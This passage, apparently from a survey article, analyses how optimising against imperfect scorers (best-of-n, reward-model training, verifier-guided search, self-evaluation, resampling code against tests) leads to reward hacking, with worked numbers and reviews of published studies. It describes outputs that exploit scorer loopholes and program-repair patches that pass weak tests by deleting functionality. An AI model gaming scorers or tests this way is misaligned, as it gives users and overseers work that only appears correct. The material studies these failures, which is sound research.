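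Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A model that produced them 1% of the time would have an average reward at least 10 points higher, and its divergence would be only 0.15 nats. With errors above a million, one output in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Best-of-n would need about a billion draws to find one error above 1,000, but training can raise the probability of an output directly. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the penalty does not rule out such a model, not that training would find it.

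They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's rewards looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards for Llama's texts, but Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that a model using it 1% of the time would have diverged from the original model by about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in average reward.

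This is only indirect evidence against heavy tails in these two models, because the tests measured the reward rather than its error and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The result is also hard to reconcile with the declines that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models, since errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality should not cause a lasting decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, though they say better searches or other reward models might reveal heavy tails. The exploitable scorer shows that dependence alone can make quality collapse, since its errors never exceed 12 and so have no heavy tail.

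### Is a decline inevitable?

Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It concerns the curve of expected true quality as the amount of search increases, and it makes three main assumptions:

- Every output has a distinct proxy score, which the researchers convert to a rank with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
- More search consistently favours higher ranks. For any two amounts of search, the ratio of the larger search's density to the smaller one's must rise with rank. The derivative of the log density with respect to the amount of search must also be continuous and rise with rank. Best-of-n satisfies both conditions, since its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹ and the derivative is 1/n + log u.
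- True quality has an upper and a lower limit.

Under these assumptions, the curve has at most one turning point, so it can take four shapes, and two facts about the scorer determine which. The start of the curve depends on ordinary candidates, because a second draw helps if rank and quality are positively correlated across the generator's outputs and hurts if they are negatively correlated. The end depends on whether quality still rises with rank at the very highest ranks.

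| | Higher-ranked candidates are generally better | Higher-ranked candidates are generally worse |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises at the very top of the ranking | Steady improvement | Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") |
| Quality falls at the very top of the ranking | Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | Steady decline |

Khalaf and colleagues use a slightly different rule for the start of the curve, based on whether quality rises with rank at the very bottom of the ranking. That rule can fail. For example, if quality rises up to the tenth percentile and falls steadily from there, the rule predicts an initial improvement, but the second draw already makes the result worse.

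Steady improvement is one of the four shapes the theorem allows, and a scorer with a constant offset produces it. A decline is unavoidable only when the scorer's highest ranks contain worse candidates than the ranks just below them, and the theorem does not establish how common such scorers are. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers built in this defect. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made proxy score and true quality identical except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made quality fall as the score rose. The curves rose and then fell, which illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often real scorers have this defect.

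The limit of one turning point is also too strong as stated. Suppose that a candidate's quality equals its rank up to the 99th percentile. Almost all of the top 1% are worthless exploits, but the highest 0.01% are excellent candidates with a quality of 1. This satisfies all of the assumptions apart from the distinct scores, which any tie-breaking rule supplies. Expected quality under best-of-n is:

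| Draws | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The curve rises, falls and rises again, approaching 1 by 100,000 draws. The proof fails because it relies on a result about averaging a fixed function, while the function in the proof changes with the amount of search. A weaker statement does hold for best-of-n: the curve cannot change direction more often than quality does moving up the ranking. When quality has a single peak along the ranking, as it does with the exploitable scorer, the curve has at most one turning point, so the four shapes are the only possibilities.

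So quality that has started to fall won't necessarily keep falling, but it will recover only if the search finds candidates that are better than the exploits and also score higher. If the scorer has a serious loophole, the exploits will often get the highest scores.

### Training, selection and prompts

Besides using a score for best-of-n, developers can use it to train the generator's weights or to revise a prompt that they reuse for later tasks. Wahi compares the three methods and finds no fixed order in how severely they exploit a scorer, so the method that can change a system most is not always the worst. The order depends on which outputs the scorer overrates and whether a method can easily make those outputs more common.

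Wahi's main illustration has five possible outputs, whose average true quality is 0.31 before any optimisation. One of its two scorers overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates a worthless output that makes up half of what the generator produces. Wahi calculated the effects of best-of-n exactly and used simple formulas to stand in for training and prompting. The training formula can shift probability freely among the five outputs, while the prompting formula can only shift it along one scale and by a limited amount.

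| Method | True quality when the scorer overrates rare, poor outputs | True quality when the scorer overrates a common, worthless output |
|---|---|---|
| Training (stand-in) | Peaks at 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting | Falls from the start |
| Best-of-n | Peaks at 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Falls from the start |
| Prompting (stand-in) | 0.60 at the largest budget | 0.04 at the largest budget |

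When overrated outputs are rare, best-of-n peaks at only eight draws, and prompting avoids the worst of the decline because it can shift the outputs only by a limited amount. When the overrated output is common, this limit doesn't protect prompting, because even a small shift is enough to favour that output. Best-of-n also gets worse immediately, with quality falling from 0.31 to 0.18 at the second draw.

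Distance from the original outputs is therefore a poor guide to how much a system has exploited its scorer. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but the scorer gives one of them a score of 1. A shift of 0.28 nats away from that output reduces the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15, while a shift of only 0.013 nats towards it raises it to 0.40.

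These calculations use invented distributions, so they do not show how often real training runs or prompts exploit their scorers. The three methods also differ in practice. Best-of-n has to find an exploit again for each new task, while an exploit in a shared prompt or in a model's weights can affect every later answer. A prompt can at least be read, but a single added line can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from the text. Training can make an output common that was previously too rare to find by sampling.

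Many systems combine these methods, which can multiply the risks. Suppose a revised prompt makes exploits of the exploitable scorer ten times as common, so that they make up one draw in a hundred. The expected quality of the highest-scoring of a hundred draws then falls from 2.08 to −0.35. The KL bound for best-of-n doesn't change, because it measures the shift from whatever generator the user samples, which now includes the new prompt. An evolutionary program search can cause the same problem without anyone revising the prompt by hand, because it puts high-scoring programs, including exploits, into later prompts.

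## How does quality change with more samples when the score comes from a learned model or a simulator?

In theory, true quality can rise steadily with more search, rise and then fall, or fall from the start. In experiments with learned scorers and simulators, it usually rises at first. Larger searches sometimes reverse part of that gain, and how soon this happens depends on the scorer and the task.

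### Ranking solutions to school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI measured an early curve of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 grade-school math problems, now known as GSM8K, trained a generator on 7,500 of them and sampled 100 solutions to each. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the answer key, then trained a verifier to predict the label. On a new problem, the loop returned the solution the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

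A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed single attempts by a 175-billion-parameter model when it sampled 100 solutions per problem. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches turned up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Accuracy most likely fell because wrong solutions were over-represented among the very highest scores. The answer key supports this explanation, because it measures true quality and the search did not use it. A lack of new ideas or ordinary noise in the scores would not make accuracy fall.

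The training labels may have contributed, because solutions with faulty reasoning were labeled correct if they reached the right number. The verifier also seems to have relied on fairly coarse cues. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which would be surprising if the verifier had to follow the reasoning closely. Coarse cues can separate typical right solutions from typical wrong ones, but among thousands of attempts, some wrong ones will show the same cues as right ones.

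A majority vote among the top-ranked solutions improved accuracy further. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. A wrong solution with a very high score can't win the vote unless other top-ranked solutions share its answer.

As Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for longer, its single attempts also kept improving, but its coverage with 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes through the data. Coverage then fell because the solutions became less varied, so they stopped training the generator after two passes.

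### Fitted curves for reward models

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so Gao and colleagues used their gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of one. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then searched against each proxy and recorded the gold score of the result, on a scale where the generator's ordinary answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

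Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-n, the gold score R closely followed

R = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights to raise the proxy score, it followed

R = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The researchers found both formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

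The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b). With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 draws.

| Draws | 1 | 10 | 100 | 147 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 1.18 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.87 |
| True quality R | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Ten draws give slightly better answers than ten thousand. Any number from about 30 to 1,000 gives quality within 5% of the peak. Quality would fall back to the generator's average only after about 24 million draws, so in this example searching too much mainly wastes computation.

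The noisy scorer from the previous section would give roughly R = 0.93d over this range, with no downward bend. Gao and colleagues similarly think that noise in the proxy lowers *a*, while *b* mostly reflects answers unlike the proxy's training data, on which the proxy is no longer accurate. The decline is much gentler than with the imaginary exploitable scorer, where answer quality collapsed between 100 and 1,000 draws, possibly because the measured curves average over many prompts, and exploits may be easy to find for some prompts and very rare for others.

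Larger proxies had a smaller b, and both constants changed smoothly enough with size that the researchers could predict the peak. In the example, reducing b to 0.2 would raise the peak from 1.00 to 1.25 and move it to about 1,400 draws. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

The generator's size mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from search than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers without search were already better. The KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both.

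Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. Plots of gold score against proxy score looked much more alike for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

### One model as the ground truth for another

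These curves show when the scores of a small proxy reward model diverge from those of the larger gold model. If both models score an answer highly but people would not, the experiment still counts it as good. Such answers may be common, because the proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and were trained on its labels. The decline could start earlier if quality were measured by human judgment.

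Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing, where this problem is especially hard to avoid. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, was right on 79% of unseen pairs. But people wrote all of those stories, so the figure doesn't establish how reliable the judge is on stories from a model trained to satisfy another judge.

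The researchers used the gold judge's verdicts to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before choosing a story and some of which answered immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the researchers used the small judges to train story-writing models, the models trained with judges that answered immediately received higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the model trained with the other judge peaked at 961.

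This experiment involved training, and best-of-n might rank the judges differently. But it shows that accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how a scorer performs when a system optimizes against it. The result also depends on the gold judge, which itself answers immediately and was trained by the same method as the small judges that did better. Those judges may therefore share some of its biases. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge, the results were inconclusive.

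### How much search the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

In their mathematical model, the quality of each response is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply:

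- A selection method that stays within K nats of random choice can gain at most σ√(2K) on average.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If a share p of these are relevant to the user's prompt, the data provide information about roughly 2pM candidates, and the best of them is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) better than a typical response.

The smaller limit applies. The researchers also show that choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair comes within a constant factor of that limit.

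If p is 1%, the gain is at most 3.3σ with ten thousand comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by just over a third. The number of useful draws grows much faster. For best-of-n, K is approximately log n − 1, so it rises by the same amount as log M when n grows in proportion to M. Ten times as many comparisons can therefore support about ten times as many draws.

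The theory assumes a scorer that gives each response its expected quality given the comparisons. With such a scorer, more search never lowers quality on average, and the gain levels off once the search has used all the information in the data. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from the way a real reward model generalizes from its data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion from a different model family. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, found the n up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best n, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and its difference from √log M was not statistically significant. For both larger proxies, √log M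 fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that the peak rises very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, whereas the proxies had to score new responses to new prompts, so it is hard to say why the formula fits so well.

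### Robot actions scored in a simulator

A simulator allows a more direct test, because researchers can add a known error to the scorer without changing the environment. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with π0.5, a model that turns images and a written instruction into robot arm movements.

At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements. The scorer simulated each sequence for five control steps and gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The simulated robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeated for up to 200 steps. The study covered 60 task cases, each run ten times at every setting, with N from 1 to 75. The tasks included placing objects without touching obstacles and working near simulated human hands.

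The researchers compared the perfect scorer, which used the same simulation as the robot's environment, with three flawed scorers. One added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. An episode counted as a safe completion if the robot finished its task without violating a safety constraint.

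| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, all flawed scorers pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Best of 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, more candidates still helped when the scorer was flawed, but by about half as much as with the perfect scorer. A completion rate measured over 600 episodes can vary by about two percentage points by chance, so the difference in completion is uncertain, but the difference in violations is much clearer. With the perfect scorer, safe completion reached about 50% with five candidates and hardly rose after that. That scorer looked only five steps ahead, and the model may also have had nothing better to propose.

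Some tasks did get worse with more candidates:

| Tasks | Flaw | Change in N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, hardest level | Arm too strong | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level | Arm too strong | 30 to 50 | 34% to 14% | 4% to 16% |
| Handing over a soda can | Noisy positions | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | None |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% |

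Khattar and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and some of the groups they examined overlap. The numbers are also small. For the soda can, for instance, successes fell from five in ten episodes to one. With 18 runs per task instead of ten, safe completion on the human-safety tasks still fell, from 77% to 64%, but the pattern for obstacle avoidance was weaker. Other curves dipped and recovered. The table shows that reversals can happen on particular tasks, but not how common they are.

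Not every reversal is clearly exploitation. In both groups where the arm was too strong, the average predicted score also fell as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. The clearest divergence between predicted and true scores came from a task with a frying pan and noisy positions. Between 5 and 75 candidates, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulation fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot always completed this task with the perfect scorer but almost never with the flawed one.

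The researchers also counted *missed unsafe choices*, in which the scorer predicted no violation but the chosen action caused one. As N grew, these rose from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong, across 400 episodes per setting. For noisy positions, the researchers returned to saved decisions and chose the action with the most predicted progress among those predicted to be safe. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that increase may come from the counting method, which left out decisions where no candidate was predicted to be safe. It left out 268 decisions at five candidates, probably at risky moments, and none at 75. A rule that uses only the scorer's predictions can't filter out missed unsafe choices, because the scorer rates those actions as safe.

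Two changes to selection had mixed results. The first was soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(β × rescaled score). With a large β, it almost always picks the top candidate, and with β = 0 it ignores the scores. With 75 candidates and the best β for each flaw, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. With noisy positions it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Violations fell in all three cases. However, no single β was best for every flaw, and the researchers compared β values on the same tasks they used for the reported results. The 53.0% is higher than the perfect scorer's 49.8%. If that isn't chance, always taking the top score can be a mistake even when the simulation is exact, because the score covers only the next five steps.

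The other change was to refit the weights on safety and progress for each flaw. On the hardest human-safety tasks with an arm that was too strong, this turned the decline between 30 and 75 candidates into an increase from 80% to 86%. Across all the tasks held out from fitting, safe completion with that flaw was only 53.9%, compared with 52.3% for soft selection under the original weights. When the arm was too weak, refitting lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero, and both safe completions and violations increased.

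### Scoring partial solutions

A loop can also score partial solutions and continue only those with the highest scores. In step-level beam search, the generator writes K possible first steps, the loop keeps the b that score highest, and the generator extends each of them in K/b ways. This repeats until b solutions are complete. Some scorers estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Others, called process reward models, estimate whether each step is correct.

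*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to use extra computation, including search with process reward models, and found that the best choice depends strongly on how hard the prompt is. Adapting the method to each prompt made the extra computation more than four times as efficient as best-of-n.

However, guided search can lose its advantage as it produces more solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the coverage of guided search and repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. On GSM8K, when each method produced one solution, search with a process reward model had coverage over 20 percentage points higher than repeated sampling. With 16 solutions each, search had lower coverage, and with 32 it was about five points lower.

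The losses were larger on harder problems. The next table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on the MATH benchmark, in percentage points of coverage, for one of the generators and a scorer that estimates the chance of success.

| Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, trained only on easier levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
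| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

The comparison even favours guided search, because it counts only finished solutions and leaves out discarded steps. In these tests, guided search generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any finished solution is correct, so a bad final choice cannot explain the gap. The search had already discarded every path to a correct answer. Yu and colleagues examined the failures of one version of the search and found that in 77% to 89% of them, the generator had produced usable partial solutions at every step, but the scorer had ranked them too low at some point. Small error rates add up over many steps. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping a usable path at each of ten steps, and the errors are independent, it has only a 60% chance of still having one at the end.

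Coverage barely rises in such a search even though the generator can still produce new solutions, as repeated sampling from the same generator shows. Choosing partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised the share of selection steps that kept a usable path by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. The largest gains were on difficulty levels missing from the scorer's training data. The researchers did not measure how much this improved the finished solutions.

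### Models that judge their own answers

The generator can also score its own candidates, which avoids training a separate scorer. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) studied how far this can close the gap between the success rate of a single attempt and coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one of several attempts. The gap is still large for leading models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of computer tasks, coverage with five attempts exceeds single-attempt success by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

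Suppose a model scores a wrong solution at least as high as a correct one with probability p. That error can be split into two parts,

p = p² + p(1 − p),

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Variance comes from inconsistent judgments, and averaging many judgments reduces it. But averaging can also make a mistake permanent. Imagine one pair that the model misorders 30% of the time and another that it misorders 70% of the time. With enough repetition, it will usually settle on the right order for the first pair and the wrong order for the second. The average error is 50% before and after, but now all of it is bias.

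Buvanesh and colleagues found much the same pattern when they spent more computation on judging. They tested two open-weight models on mathematics, programming and puzzle benchmarks, with 128 candidates per problem. Their method, SCORPIO, randomly divides the candidates into groups of four, has the model score the candidates in each group together, and averages each candidate's scores over several rounds with new groups. It beat the best alternative by 2 to 7 percentage points in mathematics and puzzles and roughly matched it in programming, but its accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

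Variance kept falling with more judging, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate these trends and estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. They saw a similar plateau with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Its choices among eight candidates stayed about 9 points below coverage. In a preliminary test, replacing one model's judgments of its own solutions with other models' judgments reduced the bias.

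Self-evaluation can also guide a search over partial solutions. The researchers had the model score its unfinished solutions every 2,048 tokens and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. This beat the best alternative by 10 points on programming but matched it on competition mathematics. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points, though the results still fell short of coverage.

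More candidates can also hurt when nothing scores them. In recursive self-aggregation, a model repeatedly reads random subsets of its earlier answers and writes new ones meant to combine and improve them. On the programming benchmark, increasing the pool from 8 to 128 answers used about 16 times as much computation but lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, the model sometimes tried to call an external tool instead of submitting a program, which always counted as a failure. With 128 answers in the pool, these tool calls grew from 5.8% of responses in the first round to 40% in the last, because the model kept copying them from earlier answers. Using SCORPIO to keep only the better half of the pool after each round almost eliminated the tool calls and raised accuracy on that problem from 40% to 87%.

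## How far can resampling code against tests go?

A program either passes a test suite or fails it, so the simplest way to search is to keep sampling until one passes, which researchers call resampling. The programmer with the list function would have done better with this method than by keeping the fastest version that passed. Because 98% of passing versions were correct, the first one to pass would have had a 98% chance of being correct, and a longer search would not have changed that. With pass/fail scoring, quality rises towards a ceiling as the number of samples grows, and then stays there.

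### The ceiling

Suppose each sampled program has probability c of being correct and probability f of being wrong but passing the tests. Every correct program passes, and the loop returns the first one to pass.

1. The loop stops at draw k if the first k − 1 programs fail and the next one passes, which has probability (1 − c − f)ᵏ⁻¹(c + f).
2. It stops there with a correct program with probability (1 − c − f)ᵏ⁻¹c.
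3. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the returned program is correct, c/(c + f). The draw number k cancels out, so the result is the same for any budget.

Within n draws, the loop returns a correct program with probability

[c/(c + f)] · [1 − (1 − c − f)ⁿ],

which rises with n but never exceeds c/(c + f).

On a task with c = 0.5 and f = 0.01, an accepted program is correct 98% of the time. On a harder task with c = 0.001 and f = 0.02, 200 draws yield an accepted program 98.6% of the time, but that program is correct only 4.8% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the same 200 draws would yield a correct program 18% of the time, and enough draws would almost always yield one. With the flawed verifier, more draws don't raise the 4.8% chance that an accepted program is correct.

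The tests reject 98% of wrong programs in both cases. The difference comes from the generator, which on the harder task writes twenty false positives for every correct program. Only a better generator, better tests or a way to choose among the programs that pass can raise the ceiling.

### Why false positives accumulate on hard tasks

Suppose a user has equal numbers of these easy and hard tasks and gives each the same budget. In the last column of the table, the penalty for a wrong program equals the value of a correct one.

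| Draws allowed per task | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.5% | 73% | 24 points |
| 5 | 48% | 6% | 46% | 42 points |
| 20 | 50% | 17% | 33% | 32 points |
| 200 | 51% | 48% | 1% | 3 points |

After five draws, the loop has accepted a program for 97% of the easy tasks but only 10% of the hard ones. Almost every program that passes from then on is for a hard task and is probably wrong. Late acceptances are worse on average only because they come from harder tasks. On any single task, a program accepted on the hundredth draw is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

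Five draws is the best budget in this example. If the penalty for a wrong program were four times the value of a correct one, three would be best, and with no penalty, more draws would always help. In general, if the penalty is C times the value of a correct program, returning a passing program is worthwhile only when the ceiling for its task is above C/(1 + C), which is 50% for C = 1 and 80% for C = 4. Users rarely know the ceiling for a particular task, but a long run of failures suggests that it is low.

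### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

Software engineers encountered the same problem before language models could write useful programs. An automatic repair system takes a buggy program and its test suite, generates candidate patches, and accepts those that make the program pass. GenProg, an early system, used genetic programming, which mutates and recombines pieces of code. A 2012 study of GenProg by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each.

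Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches had been accepted only because of errors in the evaluation code, and did not produce the right outputs on the tests used to validate them. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were also incorrect, and each amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Deleting functionality is often an easy way to pass a weak test. For example, if a test checks only that a program no longer crashes on a certain file, a patch can pass by removing the code that reads the file.

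Rerunning the original tests properly would have exposed the first problem, but exposing the second takes different tests. *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used GenProg and another tool to repair small programs by novice programmers, then judged the patches with independent tests. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix something. Patches were better when the tests used for the repair covered more of the program. The novices' own fixes overfitted too, and the tools did no worse.

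*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) compared the number of correct patches with the number of false positives, which are incorrect patches that pass every test. For a typical bug, the set of patches that a system could produce contained at most one correct patch, while false positives were often orders of magnitude more common. Enlarging the set added correct patches for more bugs, but the system could still repair fewer bugs correctly, partly because it found false positives first.

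Later systems therefore used information beyond the test results. Some learned from past human fixes which patches looked plausible and tried those first. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared how a program ran before and after a patch. A correct patch should change runs that already succeeded only a little, and runs that failed more. The method filtered out 56% of the incorrect patches in their sample without rejecting any correct ones.

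Datasets for training and evaluating code-writing models had similar problems. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind read programs that their model had written and that had passed the tests. In existing datasets, between 30% and 60% of these programs were wrong. For their own dataset, CodeContests, they made many more tests by altering existing inputs and keeping those on which known correct programs agreed. This reduced the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%.

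Those percentages estimate f/(c + f), the share of passing programs that are wrong, so they depend on the generator as well as the tests. A model that solves the same problems less often would probably have a higher share. The 4% may therefore not hold for CodeContests results that rely on one success in thousands of attempts.

### Can a weak model catch up by sampling more?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for a range of language models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose tests leave many cases unchecked. They used the original tests as the verifier and measured true quality with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests.

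Each model, from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o, wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, out of all those that passed the original tests. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families.

A weak model cannot match a strong model by resampling, no matter how many samples it draws, if the share of its test-passing programs that are correct is lower than the strong model's accuracy on one attempt. For several models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

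Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. But the measured relationship doesn't show that a weak model's wrong programs are harder to catch, because the same pattern would appear if the tests were equally good at catching every model's mistakes. If the tests reject 95% of wrong programs from any model, the ceiling is 99% for a model that gets a task right 80% of the time and 83% for one that gets it right 20% of the time.

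The gap came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong, and weak and strong models differed more on these tasks. The extended tests also had faults. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the extended tests, mainly because of a bug in how those tests compared large numbers. They dropped another 43 tasks across the two benchmarks because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones.

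A close look at ten false positives showed what kinds of errors the tests missed. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. Some of these errors are debatable, since the tasks often don't specify what should happen in unusual cases. False positives were also less readable on average, for example because they broke the requested naming rules more often.

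#### When errors have a cost

In a second experiment, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for returning nothing, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a false positive. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts.

At a cost of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted, and it was often below ten across the experiments. When the cost was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. The best number is low for the same reason as in the table above. The models solved most easy tasks within a few attempts, so the solutions that passed later came mainly from hard tasks.

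For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that divides tasks into easy and hard. In this fit, Llama has an 87% chance per attempt of solving each easy task (58% of the total) and a 13% chance of solving each hard one (42%), and the tests reject three quarters of wrong programs. The ceilings are then 96% for the easy tasks and 37% for the hard ones. With costs of 0.7 to 2, the best number of attempts in this fit is three or fewer.

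The best number of attempts varied widely between models. The share of wrong results rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore use far more attempts when the penalty for a wrong result was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

#### How far the result extends

The formula for the ceiling applies to any generator and verifier that fit its assumptions, but the measurements cover only short tasks and models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models would probably solve most of these tasks on the first attempt, so resampling would add little. On harder software tasks, a strong model can have the same low c that a weak model has on HumanEval. How many false positives it produces there depends on the tests for those tasks, which this study did not measure.

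People wrote the original tests, but in practice a language model often writes them. These tests may reject correct programs or be based on the same misreading of the task as the generated code. A model can also write far more tests than a person would, so model-written tests could make resampling work better or worse.

The optimal number of attempts is low because errors carry a penalty. Without a penalty, average correctness keeps rising with more attempts, if only slightly. A wrong result may waste a few minutes for a programmer who reads every result before using it, but it could introduce a security hole if a system installs code automatically. Stroebl and colleagues did not estimate the penalty for any real setting.

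### The trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection

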